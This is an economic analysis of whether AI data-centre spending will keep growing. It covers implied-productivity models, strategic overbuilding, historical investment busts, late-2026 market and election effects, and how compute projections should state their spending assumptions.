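The post takes its figures from Wachter and Wachter, who make the argument more carefully. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Companies in the AI sector keep buying equipment until the last dollar of it is expected to earn just what it costs. They want a 15% return and the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so that dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. In the simplest case:

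**α × (z ÷ K)^(1−α) = r + δ**

The left side is what one more dollar of capital earns. K is the amount of capital, z is its productivity, and α is capital's share of output, set at one third. The right side is the required return r plus depreciation δ. If the right side doesn't change, z ÷ K can't change either. A company that multiplies its capital by 2.7 must therefore believe that productivity has risen by the same factor.

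To find the factor, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out equipment, which implies a starting stock of $620 billion. They then ask what jump in productivity would justify spending $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If the desired stock rises 2.69-fold, to about $1,670 billion, companies spend roughly $1,200 billion to reach it and another $1,250 billion to replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years, which together match the observed total. The required return cancels out, so the factor is the same whether investors want 10% or 20%.

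The starting stock matters much more. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued at the same level, the same method would give a factor of about 4.4.

### Where the 5 to 58 points come from

The AI sector produced only about 3% of US output before the jump, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter get the larger figures by assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

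| | No further jump | One further jump | Two further jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Productivity of AI capital (before = 1) | 2.7 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| Added GDP growth by 2030, percentage points | 5 | 20 | 58 |
| AI sector's share of output | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Yearly AI spending afterwards, $ billions | 441 | 1,186 | 3,192 |

Only the 5 points come from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will occur, and they assumed that any new jump would be as large as the first. The figures also leave out any benefit that cheaper AI brings to the rest of the economy, which would make them too low.

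The last row is the most useful for projecting compute. If no further jump comes, spending settles at $441 billion a year, a little over half of what the five companies plan to spend in 2026. Spending would fall even though investors had been right about the first jump, because companies would only need to replace old equipment. Even after two further jumps, spending would settle at about half of the $6.6 trillion a year that 1.7-fold annual growth would require by 2030. The model therefore gives little support to the investment assumption, even if the companies do hold the beliefs it implies.

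### What the companies must believe, and whether they are right

If the companies are maximising their value, the calculation shows roughly what they must expect, but it can't show that they are right. If they had spent twice as much because of a fad, the same formula would have given a factor of about 4.9 instead of 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Jessica Wachter said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026) that rational investment was "our a priori assumption". She defended it on the grounds that the largest US companies have allocated capital quite successfully over the past 20 years. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, replied that these companies had grown mainly by buying competitors, and that Meta's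 own large projects, such as the metaverse, had mostly failed. Neither record is a close guide to a build-out this large, in which the companies are all investing in the same technology.

Wachter and Wachter also repeated the calculation for each company, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity increase is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. These companies run similar chips for overlapping customers, so Oracle's equipment is unlikely to improve three times as much as Amazon's. The difference more likely reflects Oracle's small starting size, the market share it hopes to win, and the many warehouses included in Amazon's 2022 spending. The companies can't all win share from one another, so some must be expecting too much.

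The evidence is also partly circular, because the estimate for 2027, which makes up 44% of the spending in the calculation, rests partly on expected revenue. For Oracle, Wachter and Wachter multiplied the company's revenue guidance of $90 billion for its 2027 fiscal year by the previous year's ratio of spending to revenue, then did the same with projected revenue for the following year. (The two results average about $79 billion, well below the $105 billion in their table.) The commitments behind the Amazon estimate also depend on OpenAI's and Anthropic's future sales or funding.

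Anyone who cites this spending as evidence that revenue will come is therefore partly using the revenue forecast to support itself. Leaving out 2027 removes most of this circularity, but it lowers the factor to about 2.0 and the added growth to about 3 points.

Share prices can create another circle. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models investors who overestimate the return on AI capital and only gradually learn the truth. Their optimism raises share prices, which leads companies to invest more. If investors learn the truth early, the economy returns to where it started. If they learn it after companies have installed enough capital, share prices fall, but the larger capital stock can sustain itself because its wealthier owners save more, which lowers interest rates. In that case, heavy investment would have lasting effects even though the returns investors expected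 never came.

### Other reasons to spend

Companies may also spend because they fear losing customers to rivals. In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, published by Sequoia Capital, Cahn imagines a company that knows AI will be as important as the internet and has no competitors. He thinks it would build slowly, wait for some revenue and improve its data-centre designs as it learned. On this view, companies build because they believe in AI, and competition makes them build faster. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each had a share of a $250 billion cloud market to defend, so whenever one expanded, the others had a reason to follow.

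This can lead to poor returns. Suppose two cloud companies each earn $100 billion. Building new data centres costs $30 billion, and a company that builds alone takes $50 billion of business from the other.

| Profits of A and B, $ billions | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 100 and 100 | 50 and 120 |
| A builds | 120 and 50 | 70 and 70 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by building, and the same is true for B. Building is therefore sensible for each company, but when both build, they spend $60 billion between them without gaining any new sales. Each ends up with $30 billion less than if both had waited. Wachter and Wachter's formula would count that $60 billion as a sign of higher productivity. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) notes that defensive spending can protect a company's position and still destroy value.

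Apple's behaviour fits this explanation. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Apple has been cautious about AI and has not raised its capital expenditure the way Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have. If heavy spending is evidence of what well-informed companies believe, Apple's restraint should be too. But Apple has no large cloud business to defend, so it could share its rivals' view of AI and still have less reason to invest.

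Companies also have a reason to hurry because land, power and labour are scarce. Cahn points out that a company that doesn't secure them now may lose them to someone else, and that smaller companies fear they'll never get another chance. A site with a power connection can be worth buying even if its owner isn't sure when it will need it. This reasoning is weaker for chips, which account for much of the spending but lose value quickly in storage. Cahn adds that overbuilding may also protect a company from competitors, since only companies that can survive large write-offs can then afford to compete.

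Some founders can also take risks that other shareholders might refuse. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, which, according to Fortune (2025), has committed at least $600 billion to US data centres and infrastructure through 2028. Molla reports in *Zuckerberg* that he called an AI bubble "quite possible" but said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars was a smaller risk than building too slowly and missing superintelligence. Founders' control can't explain the whole build-out, because Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder and account for about half of the five companies' planned spending in 2026.

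By Zuckerberg's argument, spending can be rational even when the returns probably won't come. Suppose a company spends $200 billion for a 5% chance of a $10 trillion payoff. The expected payoff is $500 billion, so the bet is worth making even though the company has a 95% chance of losing its money. Small changes in belief can also reverse the decision. If the company lowered its estimate from 5% to 1%, the expected payoff would fall to $100 billion and the spending would no longer make sense.

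### Do the largest plans need AGI?

Cahn extended this idea in 2025 in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. He argued that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade, which included plans for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were increasingly concentrating on selling existing models. Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were going much further, and he could explain their strategy only as a bet on AGI.

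He compared the probability of AGI implied by companies' spending with the probability based on what scientists were saying. Spending was rising, while prominent researchers were pushing back their forecasts and GPT-5 had brought only modest progress. In an outlook for 2026 published by Sequoia Capital, he described a new consensus that AGI would come in the 2030s at the earliest, and warned that the data centres being built might be out of date by then.

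Events since then have weakened the argument. METR's measurements show AI progress speeding up in 2026, whereas Cahn thought it was tapering off. Revenue has also grown much faster than he might have expected. He put OpenAI's run rate at more than $12 billion and Anthropic's at more than $5 billion, but their combined run rate is now about $131 billion. Cahn now sees AI coding as a clearer way to earn money. AI can evidently support far more spending now than it could in 2025, even without AGI.

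The largest plans, for 100 to 250 gigawatts, would cost $4 trillion to $10 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's typical cost of about $41 billion a gigawatt. If all the equipment lasts five years, and we double the cost to allow for margin as Cahn does, these plans would need $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion of revenue a year, or 12 to 31 times the two developers' run rate. If sellers kept a third of the value they created, AI would have to do work worth 8% to 20% of the world's wages. That is less than AGI would make possible, but far more than AI does today. Cahn's "nothing short of AGI" is therefore too strong, but he was right that these plans need AI to take over a substantial share of human work.

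### How much should the world invest?

Wachter and Wachter start from spending and work out what companies must believe. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead starts from assumptions about technology and calculates the best level of investment. In the model, investment buys chips and research, the resulting compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Expanding too quickly raises costs.

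With its default settings, the model's optimal investment for 2025 is the $25 trillion mentioned earlier, about 60 times what the five hyperscalers spent that year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) attributes the figure largely to the value of automating the world's work sooner.

In GATE, a single "social planner" chooses investment for the whole world, knows in advance how automation will unfold, and counts every benefit to consumers as its own. A real company receives only what its customers pay, has to persuade lenders, and can lose its market to a rival. Epoch AI left out market structure to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

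Users can make the planner less certain. In one test, Potlogea and Ho had it assign a 50% chance to AI never automating more than 30% of tasks, and also made it undervalue research. The best initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than anyone spends. These settings change only the planner's beliefs, and the model still assumes that AI will automate everything.

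Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap between GATE's projections and actual spending. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may see flaws in the model, but they also take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. That evidence is weak, because the model assumes full automation, which real investors are unsure about. GATE shows that very large investments could be worthwhile if full automation is achievable, but it can't be used to forecast what companies will spend.

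## What happens when investors lose confidence?

Two earlier infrastructure booms, British railways in the 1840s and American telecommunications around 2000, ended after investors stopped expecting good returns. In both cases, share prices fell well before most of the spending did, and much of the track and cable outlasted the companies that paid for it.

### Two earlier booms

Shares in British railways peaked in the summer of 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about 7% of GDP. Investors had bought their shares with a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, which the companies could demand as they built. So shareholders kept paying for track while their shares fell by roughly two thirds between 1845 and 1850. After 1847, construction spending dropped by about three quarters in four years. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament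 had authorised, but the network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850.

Shares in American telecommunications companies peaked in March 2000. The companies cut their capital expenditure by about half between 2000 and 2003, mostly in 2002. Croucher describes many bankruptcies, but adds that demand eventually caught up with the networks. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and later sold a controlling stake for $250 million. Buyers who paid so little could sell capacity cheaply and still make a profit.

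| | British railways | US telecommunications | AI build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak investment, share of GDP | about 7% | about 1.5% | 2.5% in 2026 |
| Share prices peaked | summer 1845 | March 2000 | October 2026, so far |
| Spending peaked | 1847 | 2000 | still rising |
| Fall in spending | three quarters in four years | half in three years | – |

The AI column compares the five hyperscalers' worldwide spending with US GDP. If AI followed the timing of the earlier booms, the steepest cuts would come in late 2028 or after. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that steady spending in the months after a market fall is weak evidence that it will last.

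A fall in AI spending would reduce purchases of compute less than the fall in railway spending reduced new track, because chips keep improving. Suppose AI spending fell by half over three years, as in telecommunications, while the compute each dollar buys kept growing 1.49-fold a year. The industry would buy 65% more compute in the third year than at the start, and capacity would grow 3.4-fold, compared with 16-fold if spending had kept rising. If spending fell by three quarters over four years, as with the railways, yearly purchases would still end up 23% higher, and capacity would grow 3.4-fold instead of 41-fold.

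The same improvement makes idle chips a much worse investment than idle fibre. A cable that lay unused in 2002 could carry traffic in 2010 once someone attached newer equipment to its ends. A chip that sat idle for eight years would compete with new ones offering about 24 times as much computing per dollar. Buildings and power connections stay useful for longer, as railway track does, so a later buyer could buy them cheaply and fill them with newer chips. Customers are also short of AI computing in 2026, whereas most of the new fibre had no traffic to carry. Today's largest spenders earn large profits from other businesses, unlike most of the companies that built the railways or the new fibre networks.

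### October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of US shares, set a record on October 6. Higher US interest rates had already made investors worry about how the neoclouds would pay for their growth.

Alphabet's results, published on October 28, showed that cloud revenue had more than doubled but that total revenue and earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts (Huamani, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). The shares closed 12.64% lower the next day (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026), which Yicai calls the company's largest one-day fall since it listed.

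AI spending was only part of the reason. Search advertising grew more slowly than some analysts had expected, and an $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's investments in other companies reduced its profit. Investors welcomed Microsoft's results the same week because its cloud business had grown quickly and it still had cash left over. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between companies that can pay for AI themselves and rivals that increasingly need outside money.

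On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in many towns backed limits on data centres. US shares rose overall the next day, although many technology shares fell, and on November 5 the whole market dropped. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed down 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%, which left the Nasdaq 11.9% below its October record. Nvidia lost 9.3%, AMD 17.3% and CoreWeave 9.8%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%.

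The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record that day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, had lost at least half their market value in a month. These companies' troubles started before the election, which gave investors a new reason to sell.

Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. The next morning its shares were trading at around $90.80, more than 6.5% below their first close, according to Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). That was still 9% above the IPO price of $83, so a leading developer could raise a record sum in a falling market.

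The Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its member companies lost over $4 trillion in value. Nvidia's shares fell 23%, even though it had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier in the month amid a personal scandal that led to scrutiny by lawmakers and regulators, and the board reinstated him the following Monday. Interest rates also contributed to the fall, as the US government was paying nearly 5% on ten-year bonds and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates.

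Cahn had warned of overbuilding since 2023, based on his estimates of required revenue. In his November 30 response, *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) argues that investors had confused capital expenditure with AI, and that spending had become unsustainable while the technology had never been stronger. He points to recent progress in chip design, electrical engineering and battery research, and expects both this progress and the fall in markets to continue. Cahn invests in young companies that would benefit from cheaper computing, so he has less to fear from an infrastructure bust than a neocloud's lenders do.

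On December 7, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. A Taiwanese news report, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026), attributes the cut to expensive borrowing, weaker credit markets, and trouble with construction and permits. The lower forecast still averages $189 billion a year, about twice what Wachter and Wachter expected xAI and four neoclouds to spend in 2026. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but Bloomberg Intelligence seems to expect the sector to grow more slowly rather than collapse.

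### What the votes can block

Data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot votes on November 3, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes what voters decided. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Five of its towns banned data centres altogether, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, which is less power than Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. A community in Wisconsin will require a public vote on any development costing over $450 million. Data centres won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

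These measures apply only in the places that passed them, so a developer can look for land elsewhere, but a statewide pause would be much harder to avoid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for one. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies. None of these results has yet stopped construction across a state, and governors may accept conditions on power and water instead of a full halt.

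The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity it expected the US to add in 2028. This is the share exposed to a possible pause, not a forecast that companies will fail to build it.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the effect. If capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in 2028, that year's additions would be 1.5 times existing capacity. Losing 30% of those additions worldwide would reduce growth to 2.05-fold. The 30% estimate covers only the United States, so the worldwide loss would be smaller. Companies could also put some of the chips in other buildings.

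Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the US is "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler is now considering sites abroad (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). A foreign site would still add to the world's compute, though perhaps a year or two later. The analyst Dan Ives estimated that companies would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US, and that up to 20% could face a much longer approval process.

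Votes like these have more effect on whether compute growth is feasible than on whether investment continues. If states restrict construction, AI may get less electricity than Epoch AI's 2024 study projected, however much money investors offer. The restrictions can also weaken confidence, because a lender has less reason to finance a data centre that may never get a permit.

### Has any large company cut its plans?

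None of the four largest spenders had cut its plans for lack of confidence when they last gave guidance, at the end of October. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion, or about 3%, because suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald notes that Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Amazon and Alphabet still expected to increase spending in 2027. Tesla, a smaller AI spender, lowered its 2026 forecast from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, but that money also pays for factories and robots.

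The four companies gave their guidance before the November falls, so the guidance doesn't show how they reacted. Alphabet plans to explain its 2027 spending when it reports its fourth-quarter results. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies said on November 20 that investors were selling because they feared spending had peaked, although he saw no "compelling evidence as yet" that it had.

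Other changes since the summer have come from smaller companies and from analysts.

| 2026 | Change | Made by | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Crusoe paused a site in Wyoming | company | commercial: it failed to win customers |
| October | Microsoft lowered 2026 spending by $5 billion | company | physical: late buildings |
| November | Ives moved the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027 | analyst | political: the elections |
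| December | Bloomberg Intelligence cut its neocloud forecast by about 40% | analysts | financial, political and physical |
| December | Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2% | analysts | partly political |

Crusoe, a data-centre developer, paused its project months before the market fell (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*). In October, Microsoft cancelled a UK project, which put the neocloud Nscale's planned flotation at risk, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reported that many other projects were falling through. A cancellation is hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone had ordered chips for the site. Developers often pursue several sites when they need only one, so they can cancel some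 without planning to buy less compute.

ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report, attributes Microsoft's $5 billion reduction to construction delays at its neocloud partners, which satellite images helped confirm. Microsoft loses little by spending the money later, but a neocloud that finishes late must keep paying interest while it waits for rent. By November, Microsoft was also tightening its oversight of some projects at Nebius, IREN and Nscale.

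The forecasts matter more for compute than any single cancellation. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the combined spending of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40% in 2027 but by only 7% to 9% in 2028. Ives also expects growth to slow markedly in 2028, after spending exceeds $1 trillion in 2027. Neither expects spending to fall. If chips' price-performance keeps improving at 49% a year and chips' share of spending stays the same, Bloomberg's figures imply that purchases of compute would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, compared with 2.5-fold recently.

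### How lost confidence reaches compute

When a company's share price falls, raising money by selling new shares becomes more expensive, and lenders may ask for higher interest. The company still has the cash it already held, so how quickly the fall affects compute depends on how much outside money the company needs.

As a rough test, the table uses the hyperscalers' third-quarter results to show how much each company would have had to cut its capital expenditure to pay for all of it from operating cash flow.

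| Third quarter of 2026, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 75.9 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
| Free cash flow | −33.5 | −9.1 | −2.1 | 18.6 |
| Reduction needed | 44% | 18% | 6% | none |

Together, the three companies with a shortfall would have spent about $45 billion less. The four would still have spent about $165 billion, roughly 45% more than a year earlier. The calculation ignores dividends, share buybacks and existing cash. The quarter was also unusually expensive for Amazon, whose shortfall over 12 months was about 20% of its spending, and Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine. Even so, these companies could keep building at close to their recent pace without any outside funding, though they couldn't go on increasing their spending 1.7-fold a year.

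Outside funding will remain important for some time. In September, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) described the same squeeze on cash across the large cloud companies. S&P Global Ratings expects six of the largest spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. The hyperscalers' managers may also choose to slow spending if shareholders keep rewarding companies with spare cash. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Croucher, would welcome slower spending because he thinks it would make the cycle last longer.

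Neoclouds are affected sooner, because most have to borrow or sell new shares before they can order chips. If a company's share price halves, it has to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount. CoreWeave could still raise money in December, when the trading firm Jane Street agreed to invest another $3 billion, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). That is about 2% of the $129 billion a year that Bloomberg Intelligence had just cut from its forecast for the sector. Smaller neoclouds with fewer orders may not find such an investor.

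If a neocloud failed, its lenders would probably sell or rent out the chips, which might lower the price of computing. Wood expects this to happen if Nvidia stops backing the more speculative buyers. A well-funded developer could then rent more chips for the same money, so the largest training runs might even grow faster for a while. Growth in compute would slow later, because the failed neoclouds would place no new orders.

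AI developers vary the most in how long they could last without new investors. Even before its flotation, Anthropic had enough cash and credit to cover about two years of its compute commitments. OpenAI would have needed to cut its third-quarter costs by about 52% to break even, though its existing funds and growing revenue mean it wouldn't have to do so immediately if new investment stopped. But it has postponed its flotation until 2027, and shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell 14.5% in a day in November.

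A developer short of money would probably keep the chips that serve paying customers and cut research first. Training compute could therefore fall behind its trend while total compute capacity was still growing. Take-or-pay contracts would limit how quickly the developer could cut spending.

Start-ups have even less room to cut costs. Cahn compares them with the software companies that survived the funding drought of 2022 by dismissing staff. Those companies could stop spending on growth and live on recurring revenue. Many AI start-ups have few employees and spend almost everything on chips, so cutting costs means offering less of their product. Cahn expects them either to sell shares at much lower valuations or to go bankrupt, and he warns that many venture funds spent their whole budgets in 2026. His argument applies best to companies that lose money on each customer, because a start-up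 whose customers cover its computing costs could stop expanding and survive.

### What could replace private money?

If lenders and shareholders withdrew, the hyperscalers' own profits would be the largest remaining source of money. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds could provide more, although they would also want a return. That leaves governments, which might accept losses for the sake of national security or economic strategy.

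Replacing the industry's spending would be very expensive even for the United States. Carey capped spending on a national project at 1% of GDP, which for the United States is about $320 billion a year, or 40% of what the five hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. The European Union's InvestAI plan, announced in February 2025, aims to raise €200 billion (about $220 billion), slightly more than the four largest US companies now spend every quarter. Most of the €200 billion would come from private investors.

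Public money could support a much larger training run if a government concentrated it on one developer. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the largest cluster of 2030 costs about $200 billion, which a programme of $320 billion a year could cover. The largest training run could then keep growing while most of the industry slowed down. Projections for the largest model could therefore diverge from those for the whole industry after a loss of confidence.

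Loan guarantees would need less money at the start. If a government guaranteed $100 billion of loans and the interest rate fell from 10% to 5% as a result, borrowers would save $5 billion a year. If the borrowers failed and their chips sold for less than they owed, the government would cover the shortfall. OpenAI's finance chief suggested federal backing for chip financing in November 2025, then withdrew the idea after criticism. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout.

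The elections made government support for AI harder to win in the United States. Texas subsidises data centres through a sales-tax exemption, which the research group Good Jobs First expects to cost the state $3.3 billion. Senator-elect James Talarico has called for Texas to end the exemption. In Ohio, 71% of people in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A government that wanted to fund AI could still buy computing for its own agencies or pay for sites in places that welcome them, but its money wouldn't remove the shortage of land, permits and power.

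## How should an assessment state the assumption?

Nobody knows whether spending on AI will keep rising after the market falls of late 2026. An assessment can still give policymakers a useful figure for future compute if it states how much money that compute would require and what would happen without that money.

### The parts of a sound statement

An assessment should first give the observed growth rate and the date of the latest data. It should then state the spending that the projection assumes, as a dollar amount as well as a growth rate, because more readers can judge whether companies will spend $6.6 trillion in 2030 than whether spending will grow 1.7-fold a year. Finally, it should give the revenue or outside finance this spending would need, the compute it would buy, and the compute that would result if spending fell short.

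The table gives these figures for four spending paths, starting from the $795 billion that the five hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. As in the earlier examples, price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, and longer runs, better utilisation and a larger share of the chips together double the largest run's compute each year for two more years. The companies' operating cash flow grows 20% a year. The revenue column comes from applying Cahn's method to data-centre purchases that follow the same spending path, with chips that last five years.

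| Spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | Outside finance, 2027–2030 | AI revenue needed in 2030 | Largest run in 2030 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.7-fold a year | $6.6 trillion | $9.1 trillion | $3.8 trillion | 165 |
| Grows 1.4-fold a year | $3.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 87 |
| Grows 1.2-fold a year | $1.6 trillion | none | $2.0 trillion | 54 |
| Levels off after 2027 | $1.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion | 42 |

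Slower spending reduces the need for outside finance more than it reduces compute. If spending grows 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, the largest run of 2030 is about half as big, but the companies need less than a third as much money from lenders and shareholders.

### One sentence, rewritten

Bengio and colleagues write that training compute has grown about fivefold a year and would reach roughly 3,000 times today's level by 2030 if the trend continued. With the figures available in December 2026, the passage could read:

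> As of November 2026, training compute for the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the five largest US data-centre companies keep raising their spending 1.7-fold a year, from $0.8 trillion in 2026 to $6.6 trillion in 2030, the largest training runs could grow about 165-fold over those four years. That spending would require about $9 trillion of outside finance and would pay off only if AI sales reached about $3.8 trillion a year by 2030. If spending instead levels off after 2027, the largest runs would grow about 40-fold.

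Many policymakers read only the summary, so it needs a short version that keeps the condition:

> The largest training runs could grow about 165-fold by 2030 if AI spending keeps rising 1.7-fold a year, or about 40-fold if it levels off after 2027.

A policymaker who read the original sentence might think that 3,000-fold growth requires only that current trends continue. The new version shows that compute would fall behind its trend even if spending kept growing at its current rate. Runs can't keep getting longer or taking a larger share of the world's chips, so with spending on trend, the largest run grows 165-fold in four years, compared with 625-fold if it grew fivefold each year. To keep compute on trend, the five companies would have to more than triple their spending every year after 2028, reaching over $25 trillion in 2030, more than two thirds of US GDP.

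Readers can also test the new version within a year. It requires the five companies to spend about $1.35 trillion in 2027, while Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion. Most other forecasts for 2027 also put growth at around 40%, so many analysts already expect spending to fall short of the required amount. Writers who want their first figure to match those forecasts can lead with the 1.4-fold path.

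The fallback figure helps with planning. If spending levels off after 2027, the largest runs still grow about 40-fold by 2030 and reach 165-fold three to four years later. A regulator would have more time to prepare but would still face much larger models.

### Energy: a separate case for falling investment

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has already published projections that include a loss of investment. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) has four cases for data centres' future electricity use.

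| Case | Main assumption | Electricity use in 2035 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | faster AI adoption, flexible supply chains | over 1,700 |
| Base | industry projections of server shipments | about 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | same demand as Base, better hardware and software | about 970 |
| Headwinds | slower adoption, falling investment, local constraints | about 700 |

In the Headwinds case, companies struggle to make money from AI and investors pull back. The stock of equipment stops growing after 2030, but data centres still do more work each year because newer equipment is more efficient.

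Readers of these cases can compare the central projection with one in which investment falls. However, the Headwinds case also includes local constraints and delays in electricity supply, so no one can tell how much of its 500 terawatt-hour difference from the Base case comes from lower investment. Its description also omits how far investment falls. A compute assessment would be clearer if it changed only spending in one case and only physical limits in another.

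The Base case also makes an assumption about investment. Its main input is the computer industry's projection of server shipments, which depends on how much the industry expects customers to buy. The IEA made this dependence explicit in its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, writing that data centres had become too expensive for companies to fund from their balance sheets alone, so growth would be "sensitive to market sentiment", including the returns investors expect. Even so, its central projection for 2030 rose only from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours.

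### Budgets: a baseline that is not a prediction

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the US federal budget for Congress. It assumes that current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place, and calls the result its baseline. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018) describes the baseline as a "neutral benchmark" for measuring the effect of new laws and says it is not meant as a prediction. *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, by the budget watchdog CRFB, notes that CBO generally makes this assumption even when it isn't the most realistic scenario, although Congress has written some exceptions into the rules.

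AI investment has no equivalent of current law. The closest thing is what companies have already promised through spending guidance, signed leases and purchase contracts. An assessment could follow those commitments until they run out, roughly at the end of 2027, and then hold spending level, which is close to the last row of the first table. This approach would separate the compute that companies have more or less committed to buying from the compute that depends on decisions they haven't made yet. It would not be a prediction that spending will stop growing.

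CBO can't avoid judgement when it forecasts the economy, so it shows how uncertain its forecasts are. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that real GDP growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. It also compares CBO's figures with those of private forecasters and the Federal Reserve. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) describes what would happen to the budget if the economy developed differently from CBO's forecast.

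CBO does not assume that the AI boom will continue either. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel 2026), the CBO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, projects that real business investment will grow 3.9% in 2026, helped by spending on generative AI and by tax incentives, and then more slowly. If the five hyperscalers spent $6.6 trillion in 2030, that alone would be about as large a share of US GDP as all private fixed investment is today, which is very hard to reconcile with CBO's forecast. A government could easily use one document to plan its budget and another to plan for AI without noticing that they make conflicting assumptions about the economy, so an AI assessment should state the conflict.

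### Climate: when readers take a condition for a forecast

Climate scientists have long argued over a scenario called RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gases and other influences add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that researchers created it in 2007 as a plausible future near the top tenth of the scenarios then available. Nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so that position didn't give RCP8.5 a 10% probability. For the same reason, a reader of the OECD's four AI scenarios shouldn't give each a 25% chance.

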